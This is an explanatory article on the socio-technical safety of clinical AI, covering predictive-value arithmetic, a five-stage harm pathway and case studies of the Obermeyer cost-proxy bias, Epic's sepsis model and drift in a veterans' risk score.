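# The socio-technical safety of clinical AI: robustness, social context and stakeholder values

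## What makes clinical AI safe or unsafe

Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that predicts, recommends or writes something for use in patient care or in decisions about who gets care. Developers give a program many past cases (records, scans, clinical notes), and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Its safety depends on the program itself, on who reads the output and what they can do about it, and on why the hospital or insurer wanted it.

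Clinical AI includes several kinds of tool. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, makes nationwide use of a risk score, a program that estimates risk from a patient's data. In colonoscopy, an image reader analyses the camera picture and marks possible growths while the doctor examines the bowel. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, clinicians have worked with an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to answer and write in ordinary language.

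*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a survey of the safety evidence, covers these three cases, and each involves a different problem. The problem with the veterans' score was in its predictions, because the share of its warnings that were correct fell over time. The problem with the colonoscopy prompts was in how doctors reacted, because they responded less as the prompts kept coming. The Kenyan case involved both the AI's advice and what people did with it. Reviewers found harmful advice in a minority of consultations, and a little over half of that advice went into the patients' final records.

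### Measuring a model

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Both start from the patient's true condition, which is exactly what a clinician looking at an alert does not know. The clinician needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the disease, and that number depends on how common the disease is:

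positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A model with the same sensitivity and specificity in two clinics can produce many more false alarms per correct flag in the clinic where the disease is rarer. For example, if 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Of its 170 flags, 80 are right, which is a positive predictive value of about 47%. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the model flags 8 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so 8 of its 107 flags are right, or about 7.5%. Staff therefore see roughly twelve false alarms for each correct flag in the second clinic, compared with one in the first.

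Taken alone, a falling positive predictive value like the one in the veterans' score could therefore mean that the model has got worse or that the outcome has become rarer among the patients it scores.

Most models produce a number rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the number triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. A healthcare manager interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) called the yes-or-no answer "a binary decision of convenience". Whoever chooses the threshold is deciding which mistakes are worse, and the accuracy figures describe the model only once that choice is made.

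Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. If a model predicts half of every patient's true risk, the ranking doesn't change, so its discrimination is unaffected. But a hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 15% would not treat those whose true risk is 20%, because the model gives them 10%.

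### From output to harm

None of these metrics measures what happens to a patient. A false alarm may take a minute of a nurse's time, or it may lead to a scan, a biopsy and weeks of worry, and use an appointment that somebody else needed. The harm depends largely on how many chances remain to catch the mistake. A clinician in Macrae's study warned that a single miss could be fatal in conditions with a narrow window for treatment, and preferred to use AI where doctors would have several more opportunities to find the disease.

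Correct outputs can also cause harm, usually because a clinic lacks the capacity to act on them. Suppose the clinic with 10% prevalence can see 100 referred patients a month, and the model's flags lead to 170 referrals. If the clinic books them in no particular order, it sees about 47 of the 80 sick patients among them in the first month. The other 33 wait, some of them behind people who aren't sick, although the model flagged all 33 correctly. Whether they are worse off than before depends on how the clinic found its patients without the model, which accuracy figures also leave out. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add the case of clinicians who are expected to verify outputs but aren't given the time or authority to do so.

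They warn against two opposite mistakes: to count every technical failure as an injury, and to assume that technically correct output is safe. Their alternative is to follow an output through the clinic, along a pathway of five stages:

1. Upstream vulnerability. Something is off before the model produces anything. The developers chose a poor target, say, or the data underrepresent a group of patients, or practice has changed since training.
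2. AI behaviour. The weakness shows up as a misclassification, an omission, false confidence or an unsafe recommendation. A correct output can also become hazardous at this stage, if the threshold does not suit the clinic.
3. Human and workflow mediation. Staff accept the output, question it, check it, put it off or ignore it.
4. Decision or system effect. What they do changes testing, treatment, referral, discharge or the use of shared resources.
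5. Harm. This covers injury and delay, unequal access or treatment, breaches of privacy or security, and extra burden on staff once it is heavy enough to make care worse.

Real events can skip stages or loop back, and someone may stop the chain at any point, so Sebin and Karaman Sebin treat each stage as a checkpoint with something to measure, a person responsible for it and a response agreed in advance. At the third stage, for instance, a hospital might measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice and how long they spend verifying outputs. If reliance proves unsafe, the hospital would redesign the alerts, restrict their use and test again.

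The article is a perspective, and nobody has validated the pathway or its checkpoints in a prospective study. It draws on literature selected to illustrate an argument, without a formal search or any grading of the evidence. It sets no numerical limits because tolerable error depends on staffing and on the alternatives. The pathway is still useful, mainly for showing how far a study goes. Many studies stop at the second stage, the model's output, or at the fourth, a decision, and very few follow patients to the end of the pathway.

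### Robustness, fit and aims

The pathway traces how harm passes from one step to the next. To identify the type of failure, it helps to ask separately whether the model performs reliably on new data, whether it fits the place where people use it, and whose aims it serves.

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when patients, equipment or practice differ from those in its training data. A regulator in Macrae's study asked at what point an algorithm "starts to decay" and how anyone would notice. A popular safeguard is to pass a case to a human whenever the model's confidence is low. A technology developer told Macrae that this can fail because neural networks, which most image readers use, can be highly confident when they are wrong, so those cases are not passed to a human.

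A robust model may still fit its surroundings badly. Macrae's interviewees described clinics that reorganise care around a fast image reader, so that patients get a result in seconds, while they are still in the room, instead of waiting weeks. If the supplier shuts down, the clinic cannot easily switch to another product, and the failure affects the whole service, however accurate the reader was.

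The same model can serve different aims. A hospital can use an AI image reader in place of a radiologist, to save money or clear a backlog, or it can keep the radiologist and use the reader as a second check. The sensitivity on the label is the same either way, but more people might catch a mistake when the reader is a second check. The interviewees closest to patients pressed hardest for that use.

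In clinical AI, misalignment means a gap between how a system behaves in use and what its stakeholders intend or value, even where the system performs its programmed task well. Stakeholders are all those who use the system, pay for it or live with its results. A plain error is a failure at the programmed task, such as marking a healthy patch of bowel as a growth. Misalignment can exist without any such error, for example when developers train a model to predict a proxy, a convenient quantity that stands in for the one that matters. More data and a better model reduce plain error, but they do not fix the choice of the wrong quantity. Sometimes a failure is of both kinds. If a system misses a patient because the hospital set a high threshold, the miss is an error in the individual case and a consequence of somebody's priorities across all the cases.

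A mathematical argument suggests that optimising a bad proxy can cause harm as well as leave some benefit unclaimed. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the argument from a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed it with Simon Zhuang. In it, a person cares about several independent features of the world but can write only some of them into the objective. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser that pushes hard on those features will take resources from the others, and the result eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards. Hadfield-Menell then interpreted the features as belonging to different people, in which case those whom the objective leaves out end up actively worse off.

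It is unclear how far this result applies to hospitals. Members of the audience pointed out that it may fail when the features are not independent, which is often the case in hospitals. For example, a patient sent home too early may come back and occupy the bed again, so an objective that counts only free beds still captures a little of the patient's interest. Most clinical models also only make predictions. The institution that acts on those predictions does the optimising, and it can optimise weakly or strongly.

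Stakeholders also value different things. Valenzuela and Harding report that the workshop's speakers had no agreed definition of alignment, and that one of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, rejected the idea of measuring a system against a single set of human wants. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) list four obstacles: who has the authority to choose the values, which values to choose, how to deal with values that change, and whether a machine can represent them in full. They conclude that complete alignment is impossible and that designers should aim for a remaining risk of harm that is limited, justified and open to revision. They are writing about robots that keep learning after release. A fixed risk score avoids some of the unknowns they worry about, but it still raises the question of who has the authority to choose the values. Patients, clinicians and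 insurers can want different things from the same score, and its target and threshold will reflect somebody's preference whether or not anyone discussed it.

### Roots in safety science

Looking at technology, people and organisation together is older than the current generation of AI. In 2010 Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, set out eight dimensions for studying computer systems in care:

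- hardware and software
- clinical content, meaning the text, numbers and images in the system
- the interface between person and computer
- people, from developers to patients
- workflow and communication
- the organisation's own policies and culture
- external rules
- measurement and monitoring

The dimensions depend on each other and have no fixed order. A hospital that rewords an alert changes the interface, and may also change the nurses' workflow. The same two researchers later applied the approach to AI in *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care* (2024).

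Macrae first built his framework from reports on the 2018 collision in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person in Tempe, Arizona. He then tested and extended it in 40 interviews with 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate healthcare AI in England. The framework sorts sources of risk into five kinds. Structural risks lie in how the parts of a system fit together, and include biases passed from old care records into new models. Organisational risks include the gap between a regulator's approval of a product and its use on a ward, which may be nobody's job to oversee. Technological risks include image-reading software that reports "nothing found" when it can recognise only certain abnormalities. Epistemic risks concern knowledge, as when software changes faster than anyone can study it. Cultural risks include overselling, which makes buyers less careful.

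The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before LLM assistants spread, and about half of the participants were regulators. The interviews record what well-placed people feared and do not count harms. Both frameworks are checklists of what to pay attention to, and the eight dimensions do not predict which hazard will matter most in a given clinic.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Much work on AI safety looks at the model itself. Companies pay experts to attack a model before release, and researchers try to train out its dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that this work rests on an assumption so familiar that people rarely state it, that safety is something a model has or lacks. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

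The fullest case against the assumption comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system of equipment, people and rules. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the field's leading theorist, Nancy Leveson, to separate safety from reliability. A model can be tested for reliability because a single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of all the components working together in their environment. On this account, high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system is reliable but harms people when used maliciously. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

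In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) made the modest argument, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on general models "upstream" and work on a product in its setting "downstream". There is a stronger argument for upstream work. Engineers fear common mode failures, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a design. If one language model sits behind the assistants in a thousand clinics and confuses two drugs, all thousand have the fault. Each clinic sees only its own few cases and cannot retrain the model, but the developer can repair it for all of them.

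But fixing a product at the source does not make it safe in any particular clinic. McDermid and colleagues describe a standard for cars that allows engineers to analyse a part separately from its use. They found that analysing an electric motor this way was harder than analysing an actual car, because the motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle and the analysis had to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

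The two camps are largely answering different questions. Cullen asks where to intervene and Dobbe asks what anyone is entitled to claim, so one can consistently improve a model and still decline to call it safe before knowing the clinic where it will be used. They disagree about Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or none. His own weather example somewhat weakens this conclusion, because it shows people working safely with a fallible source. He answers that large models are too opaque for anyone to rule out unsafe outputs, so the surrounding system must either cope with such outputs or do without the model. But system safety methods have trouble here too. Valenzuela and Harding report the concern that hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could lead to harm, presupposes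 that the analysts already know which losses they care about, and that it may struggle with chatbots, where both questions and answers are open-ended.

Dobbe's position is much the stronger one for a risk score with one output and one use. The same model had a positive predictive value of 47% in one clinic and 7.5% in another, and no one could have predicted that difference by inspecting the model alone. But when an assistant can write anything, staff cannot list in advance the errors they will have to catch, so safety depends more on the model and its developer.

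## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these scores covered about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

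The model used the previous year's insurance claims, which gave age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but its developers excluded race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent their doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

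### How equal scores came to mean unequal illness

Spending depends on how ill people are and on how much of the care they need actually reaches them. In simplified form:

cost = need × access × price

Here need is the number of chronic conditions, access is the share of the necessary care that the patient receives, and price is what a year of full treatment costs for one condition. Suppose the price is $2,500. Patient A has four conditions and receives all the care she needs, and patient B has five and receives 80% of it:

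- Patient A: 4 × 1.0 × $2,500 = $10,000
- Patient B: 5 × 0.8 × $2,500 = $10,000

A model that predicts spending perfectly gives both patients the same score, although B has an extra condition. Suppose the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. The model correctly predicts that a third patient, with four conditions and B's level of access, will cost $8,000, so this patient is not enrolled, while A, who is equally ill, is.

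Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the differences in access. The possible causes Obermeyer and colleagues suggest are transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients were randomly assigned to a Black or a White doctor, and those assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The study's own data do not show how much each cause contributed.

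### What the study measured

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, grouped by the race they had reported to the hospital. Outside researchers rarely get access to the details of a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, training target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. They could therefore compare each score with the illness and spending that followed.

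At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

By contrast, Black and White patients with the same score cost nearly the same. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients cost less only when compared with White patients who had the same number of conditions, and the difference was $1,801 a year. Simple averages hide this difference because Black patients were sicker overall and so cost more ($8,442 against $7,540).

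This is why a test against the model's own target could not reveal the fault. Such a test asks whether average cost at a given score is the same in both groups:

E[cost | score, Black] = E[cost | score, White]

That was roughly true. The programme needed a different equality to hold:

E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, White]

The first equation has no term for illness, so a developer could check it on millions of patients without learning that the second fails. Leaving race out of the inputs does not help, because the costs the model learns to predict already reflect the difference in access.

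### Correcting the ranking

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to show the size of the problem. They replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That second figure became the study's headline result, but a better model would not produce that share, because the simulation uses patients' health in the year the model predicts, which nobody knows at the time of scoring. The simulation also swaps patients in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gains a place.

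Retraining gives a more realistic picture. The researchers built three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target each one predicted. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
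|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while the other columns change much less. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies could use the illness model almost as effectively as the total-cost model, since the illness model's top group accounts for 18.2% of avoidable costs and the total-cost model's accounts for 18.7%.

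Doctors made the final decision for most candidates and could have corrected the score, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

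The manufacturer, which the study does not name, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then suggested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because the rest of the model stayed the same. However, the test used existing data, and the study did not follow patients to see whether anyone's health suffered because they were not offered a place in the program.

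### Who decides what "need" means

The manufacturer chose to predict cost, which was ordinary for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable up to a point, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. However, that is an aim of whoever pays for the care, not of the patient.

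Counting chronic conditions is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the access problem, because a condition enters the record only after a clinician diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) points out that recorded diagnoses also reflect clinicians' judgement and resources. If patient B's doctors have found only four of her five conditions, a model trained on diagnoses will treat her as no sicker than patient A. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the study's count of 4.8 conditions is too low and the true gap is wider.

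Predicting emergency visits and hospital stays instead of cost favours a different set of people. In the patient data behind *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025), 5.2% of Black patients had an emergency visit, compared with 2.0% of White patients, and 8.9% had a hospital stay, compared with 4.4%. Poor access to care can lower a patient's score in a model that predicts cost but raise it in one that predicts emergency visits, since someone who can't see a family doctor may end up in an emergency department.

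All these targets rest on the assumption that the patients in greatest need gain the most from the programme. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested a ranking that doesn't rely on it. They studied 9,266 adults on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, all of them at high risk of emergency or hospital care. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by that risk, while the other switched to ranking them by predicted benefit, meaning how much the programme would reduce their visits. When the researchers applied both rankings to the same patients, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4%. Ranking by risk favoured people with many chronic conditions and frequent past visits, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses, medication that an insurer had refused to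 cover, or a recent loss of reliable access to food. Some of the very sick patients prioritised under an illness target would therefore rank lower under a benefit target.

The clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency and hospital visits per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one person enrolled for one month), where 188 were expected. An effect that large needs caution, because nobody randomised the clinics and four of the five authors work for the company that provides the care and built the algorithm. The effect is also hard to reconcile with the programme's reach. Only 31% of the patients had contact with the care team, and the drop reported for them, 208 visits per 1,000 member-months, would explain about 64 of the 92. The rest would have to come from people the programme never reached. The small overlap between the rankings is a more solid finding, because it does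 not depend on the clinics being comparable.

Even when people agree on what a model should predict, they can disagree about what makes it fair. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) considers a model that predicts who will make ten or more medical visits in a year, and describes what three groups might want from it. Healthcare providers want similar predictions for patients with similar conditions. Public health officials want the model to find disadvantaged groups, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. Patient advocates want it not to overlook marginalised people who need care. The paper takes these preferences from the literature, not from a survey. Its example also repeats the original mistake, because a count of visits measures the care people received. A patient who needed ten visits but managed only four would not count as someone in need, so the advocates'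 test would miss her.

### Testing a target before use

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks developers directly whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering that takes a second measure of need to compare with the score. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before deployment, sets three conditions for the second measure:

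- It must not be computed from the training target, or from the data used to construct that target.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need and not of service use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

Under these conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar readings are a better check on the cost model than a count of diagnoses, because diagnosis codes were among the model's inputs. If no available measure qualifies, *RISED* treats the comparison as information only, and the hospital should look for a better measure. This is sensible, but it lets a hospital with poor data deploy a model without ever passing the test.

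It is often possible to collect better data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that nobody can observe from those that people could measure but don't, and puts detailed assessments of health needs in the second category. A hospital could assess a sample of patients in person and compare the results with the algorithm's scores.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, propose modelling the causes explicitly, with ethnicity affecting access to care and access affecting cost. They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data. A patient with a $10,000 bill could have four conditions and full access, or five conditions and 80% access, and you can't tell which from claims data alone. Whoever builds the model has to use outside knowledge about access and state their assumptions. Changing what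 the algorithm predicts also takes judgement, but a hospital can immediately see which patients move up the list.

### Which groups to compare

The study found the fault because it compared Black and White patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the study's publicly released synthetic data, which imitate the original records. It converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar predictors of illness into five "pockets". The predictions looked accurate overall, averaging 1.35 conditions per patient against an actual 1.36. But in the pocket of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the score predicted an average of 0.78 too few. It predicted too many in the other four pockets, so the errors cancelled out in the overall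 average.

The score underestimated the sickest patients of both races. Part of the racial gap arose because a larger share of Black patients than White patients were in this group (49% against 33%), and another part was a difference between Black and White patients within the group. Correcting the score for all very sick patients would reduce the first part but could leave the second unchanged. A model trained on illness had no detectable error in any subgroup. The records are synthetic and the researchers devised the conversion themselves, so the exact sizes matter less than the pattern.

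*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% used demographic groups, chiefly sex and race. Only 8% looked at insurance and 7% at income. None looked at disability or limited English, although both can plausibly keep people from care in the way the cost formula describes.

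The same researchers asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford about three predictive tools and identified 11 groups that might be at risk. One tool predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A patient pointed out that people with limited English may not understand which medicines to collect after discharge, so they could come back for a reason that has little to do with their illness. Another tool tells doctors when a repeat blood test is unlikely to add anything. A clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, because their results may look stable just when they need monitoring. These concerns come from one institution, and nobody has yet measured whether the tools fail these groups. To measure this, hospitals would need to record details such as interpreter use and unstable housing, which routine data do not reliably capture.

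## Sepsis and deterioration scores in hospital wards

The care-management score predicted cost, although its users wanted to find illness. Many hospital wards use scores that are meant to predict illness itself, often sepsis, in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that sepsis affects about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. The main treatments, fluids and antibiotics, are readily available in hospitals, but sepsis is hard to notice in time because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure are common on a ward and usually have some other cause.

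Staff already enter these signs in the electronic record, so a program can monitor every patient for them day and night. Epic Systems, a US company that sells record software to hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the latest entries in a patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who has to look at the patient and decide whether to order tests or start treatment.

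### The first independent test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of these stays.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) took this to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different quantity. A model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% of these stays correctly while missing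 every case of sepsis.

At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It detected 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was about 12%, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Even that figure overstates what the alerts added to ordinary care, since doctors had already begun to treat many of the eight-hundred-odd patients. The model flagged only 183 stays in which a septic patient had not received antibiotics in time. Dividing 6,971 by 183 gives 38 patients checked for each case where an alert could have changed the treatment.

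In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false positives. But a higher threshold also catches fewer cases, and the model was already missing most of them. Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, using billing codes to identify the cases. Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone give an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning.

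### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that uses a different method, combining many small decision trees. Each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, starting when each system switched on the new version of the model. The first version kept running without sending alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

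To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients checked per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case starting within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
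| Septic patients without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The two rows on workload differ because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays high for a day can set off dozens of alerts, most of them long before sepsis or without it. The lower figures apply if staff check each patient once during a stay, for example to put them on a watch list, and the higher ones apply if staff treat every alert as a warning about the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a further evaluation of the second version, found a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

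Sensitivity also falls when the exclusions in the last row of the table are counted. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan they made up 30% of all cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all septic patients. The loss may matter less than it seems, because people who arrive septic are often visibly ill. But the same software is less useful in a hospital with a slow laboratory, and the model's AUC doesn't reflect this.

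### Why the same model does well in one place and badly in another

One cause is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so when the order raises the score, the alert gives her no new information. A validation study can still count this alert as a success if the score rises before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore moved the cutoff earlier, to the first time a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test, which helps to show how severe sepsis is. The second version, unlike the first, performed almost as well on this stricter test, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the site.

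Another cause is that sepsis has no single test, so researchers have to define it by rule. Hospital coders usually assign billing codes after the patient has gone home, and the codes do not give the hour when sepsis began. The second version was trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which the four-site study also used. It requires a clear worsening in organ function around the time when a doctor takes a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. This gives an hour of onset, but it also makes the doctor's suspicion part of the definition. The standard definition therefore leaves out the patients whom an early warning could help most. If a patient has sepsis and nobody suspects it, nobody orders the culture, the study records the patient as not having sepsis, and a model that gave no alert is scored as correct.

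Patients also differ between hospitals. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where more patients became septic after days of treatment for something else. Wong and colleagues suggest that this later sepsis is harder to predict because the patients are more complex and many look ill for other reasons. This difference in difficulty outweighed the effect of prevalence. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, which on its own would mean more false alarms per true case, but the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan, so a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct. The thresholds varied even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. These differences remained even though all four sites had already tuned the model on their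 own data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to. Researchers call it drift when it develops over time. COVID-19 caused a sudden shift. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) cautions against blaming the model alone. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Even accurate alerts can disrupt the work of staff who already have too many very sick patients.

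### Five years of a veterans' risk score

Slower change is harder to see from inside a hospital. The best data on it come from the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates the chance that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the score's original formula, trained on 2016 data, to more than 5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, and checked the outcomes the following March. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to 18,288 more false positives.

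The study's yearly counts show whether the model got worse or the outcome became rarer. Since the score always flags the top tenth of veterans,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ 0.10

Sensitivity barely changed, from 48.4% to 47.8%, while prevalence fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. Putting the new prevalence and the old sensitivity into the formula gives 14.4%, so the lower prevalence accounts for almost all of the fall. The AUC was also stable, so the model ranked veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016.

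Its calibration did get worse. In 2016 the average predicted risk was 3.7%, and 3.8% of veterans had the outcome. In 2020 the average prediction was still 3.7%, but only 3.0% had the outcome, and the errors were largest among the veterans with the highest predicted risks. Hospitals can recalibrate a model by rescaling its predictions to match current rates. That would correct the predicted risks here but leave the same veterans in the top tenth, because rescaling doesn't change their order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change in calibration, and one that monitored only the positive predictive value might have retrained a model whose ranking was fine.

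Kolla and colleagues attribute most of the drift to the pandemic because they found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores, but the timing fits only partly. The largest single drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only until March 2020, so the pandemic overlapped with just the last few weeks. Something else probably changed in how often veterans went into hospital, or in how often the records showed it. The pandemic is a more natural explanation for the following year, but it complicates the meaning of a false positive, because a veteran who fell ill and avoided hospital for fear of infection counts as wrongly flagged. Access to care distorts this target much as it distorted cost in the care-management score.

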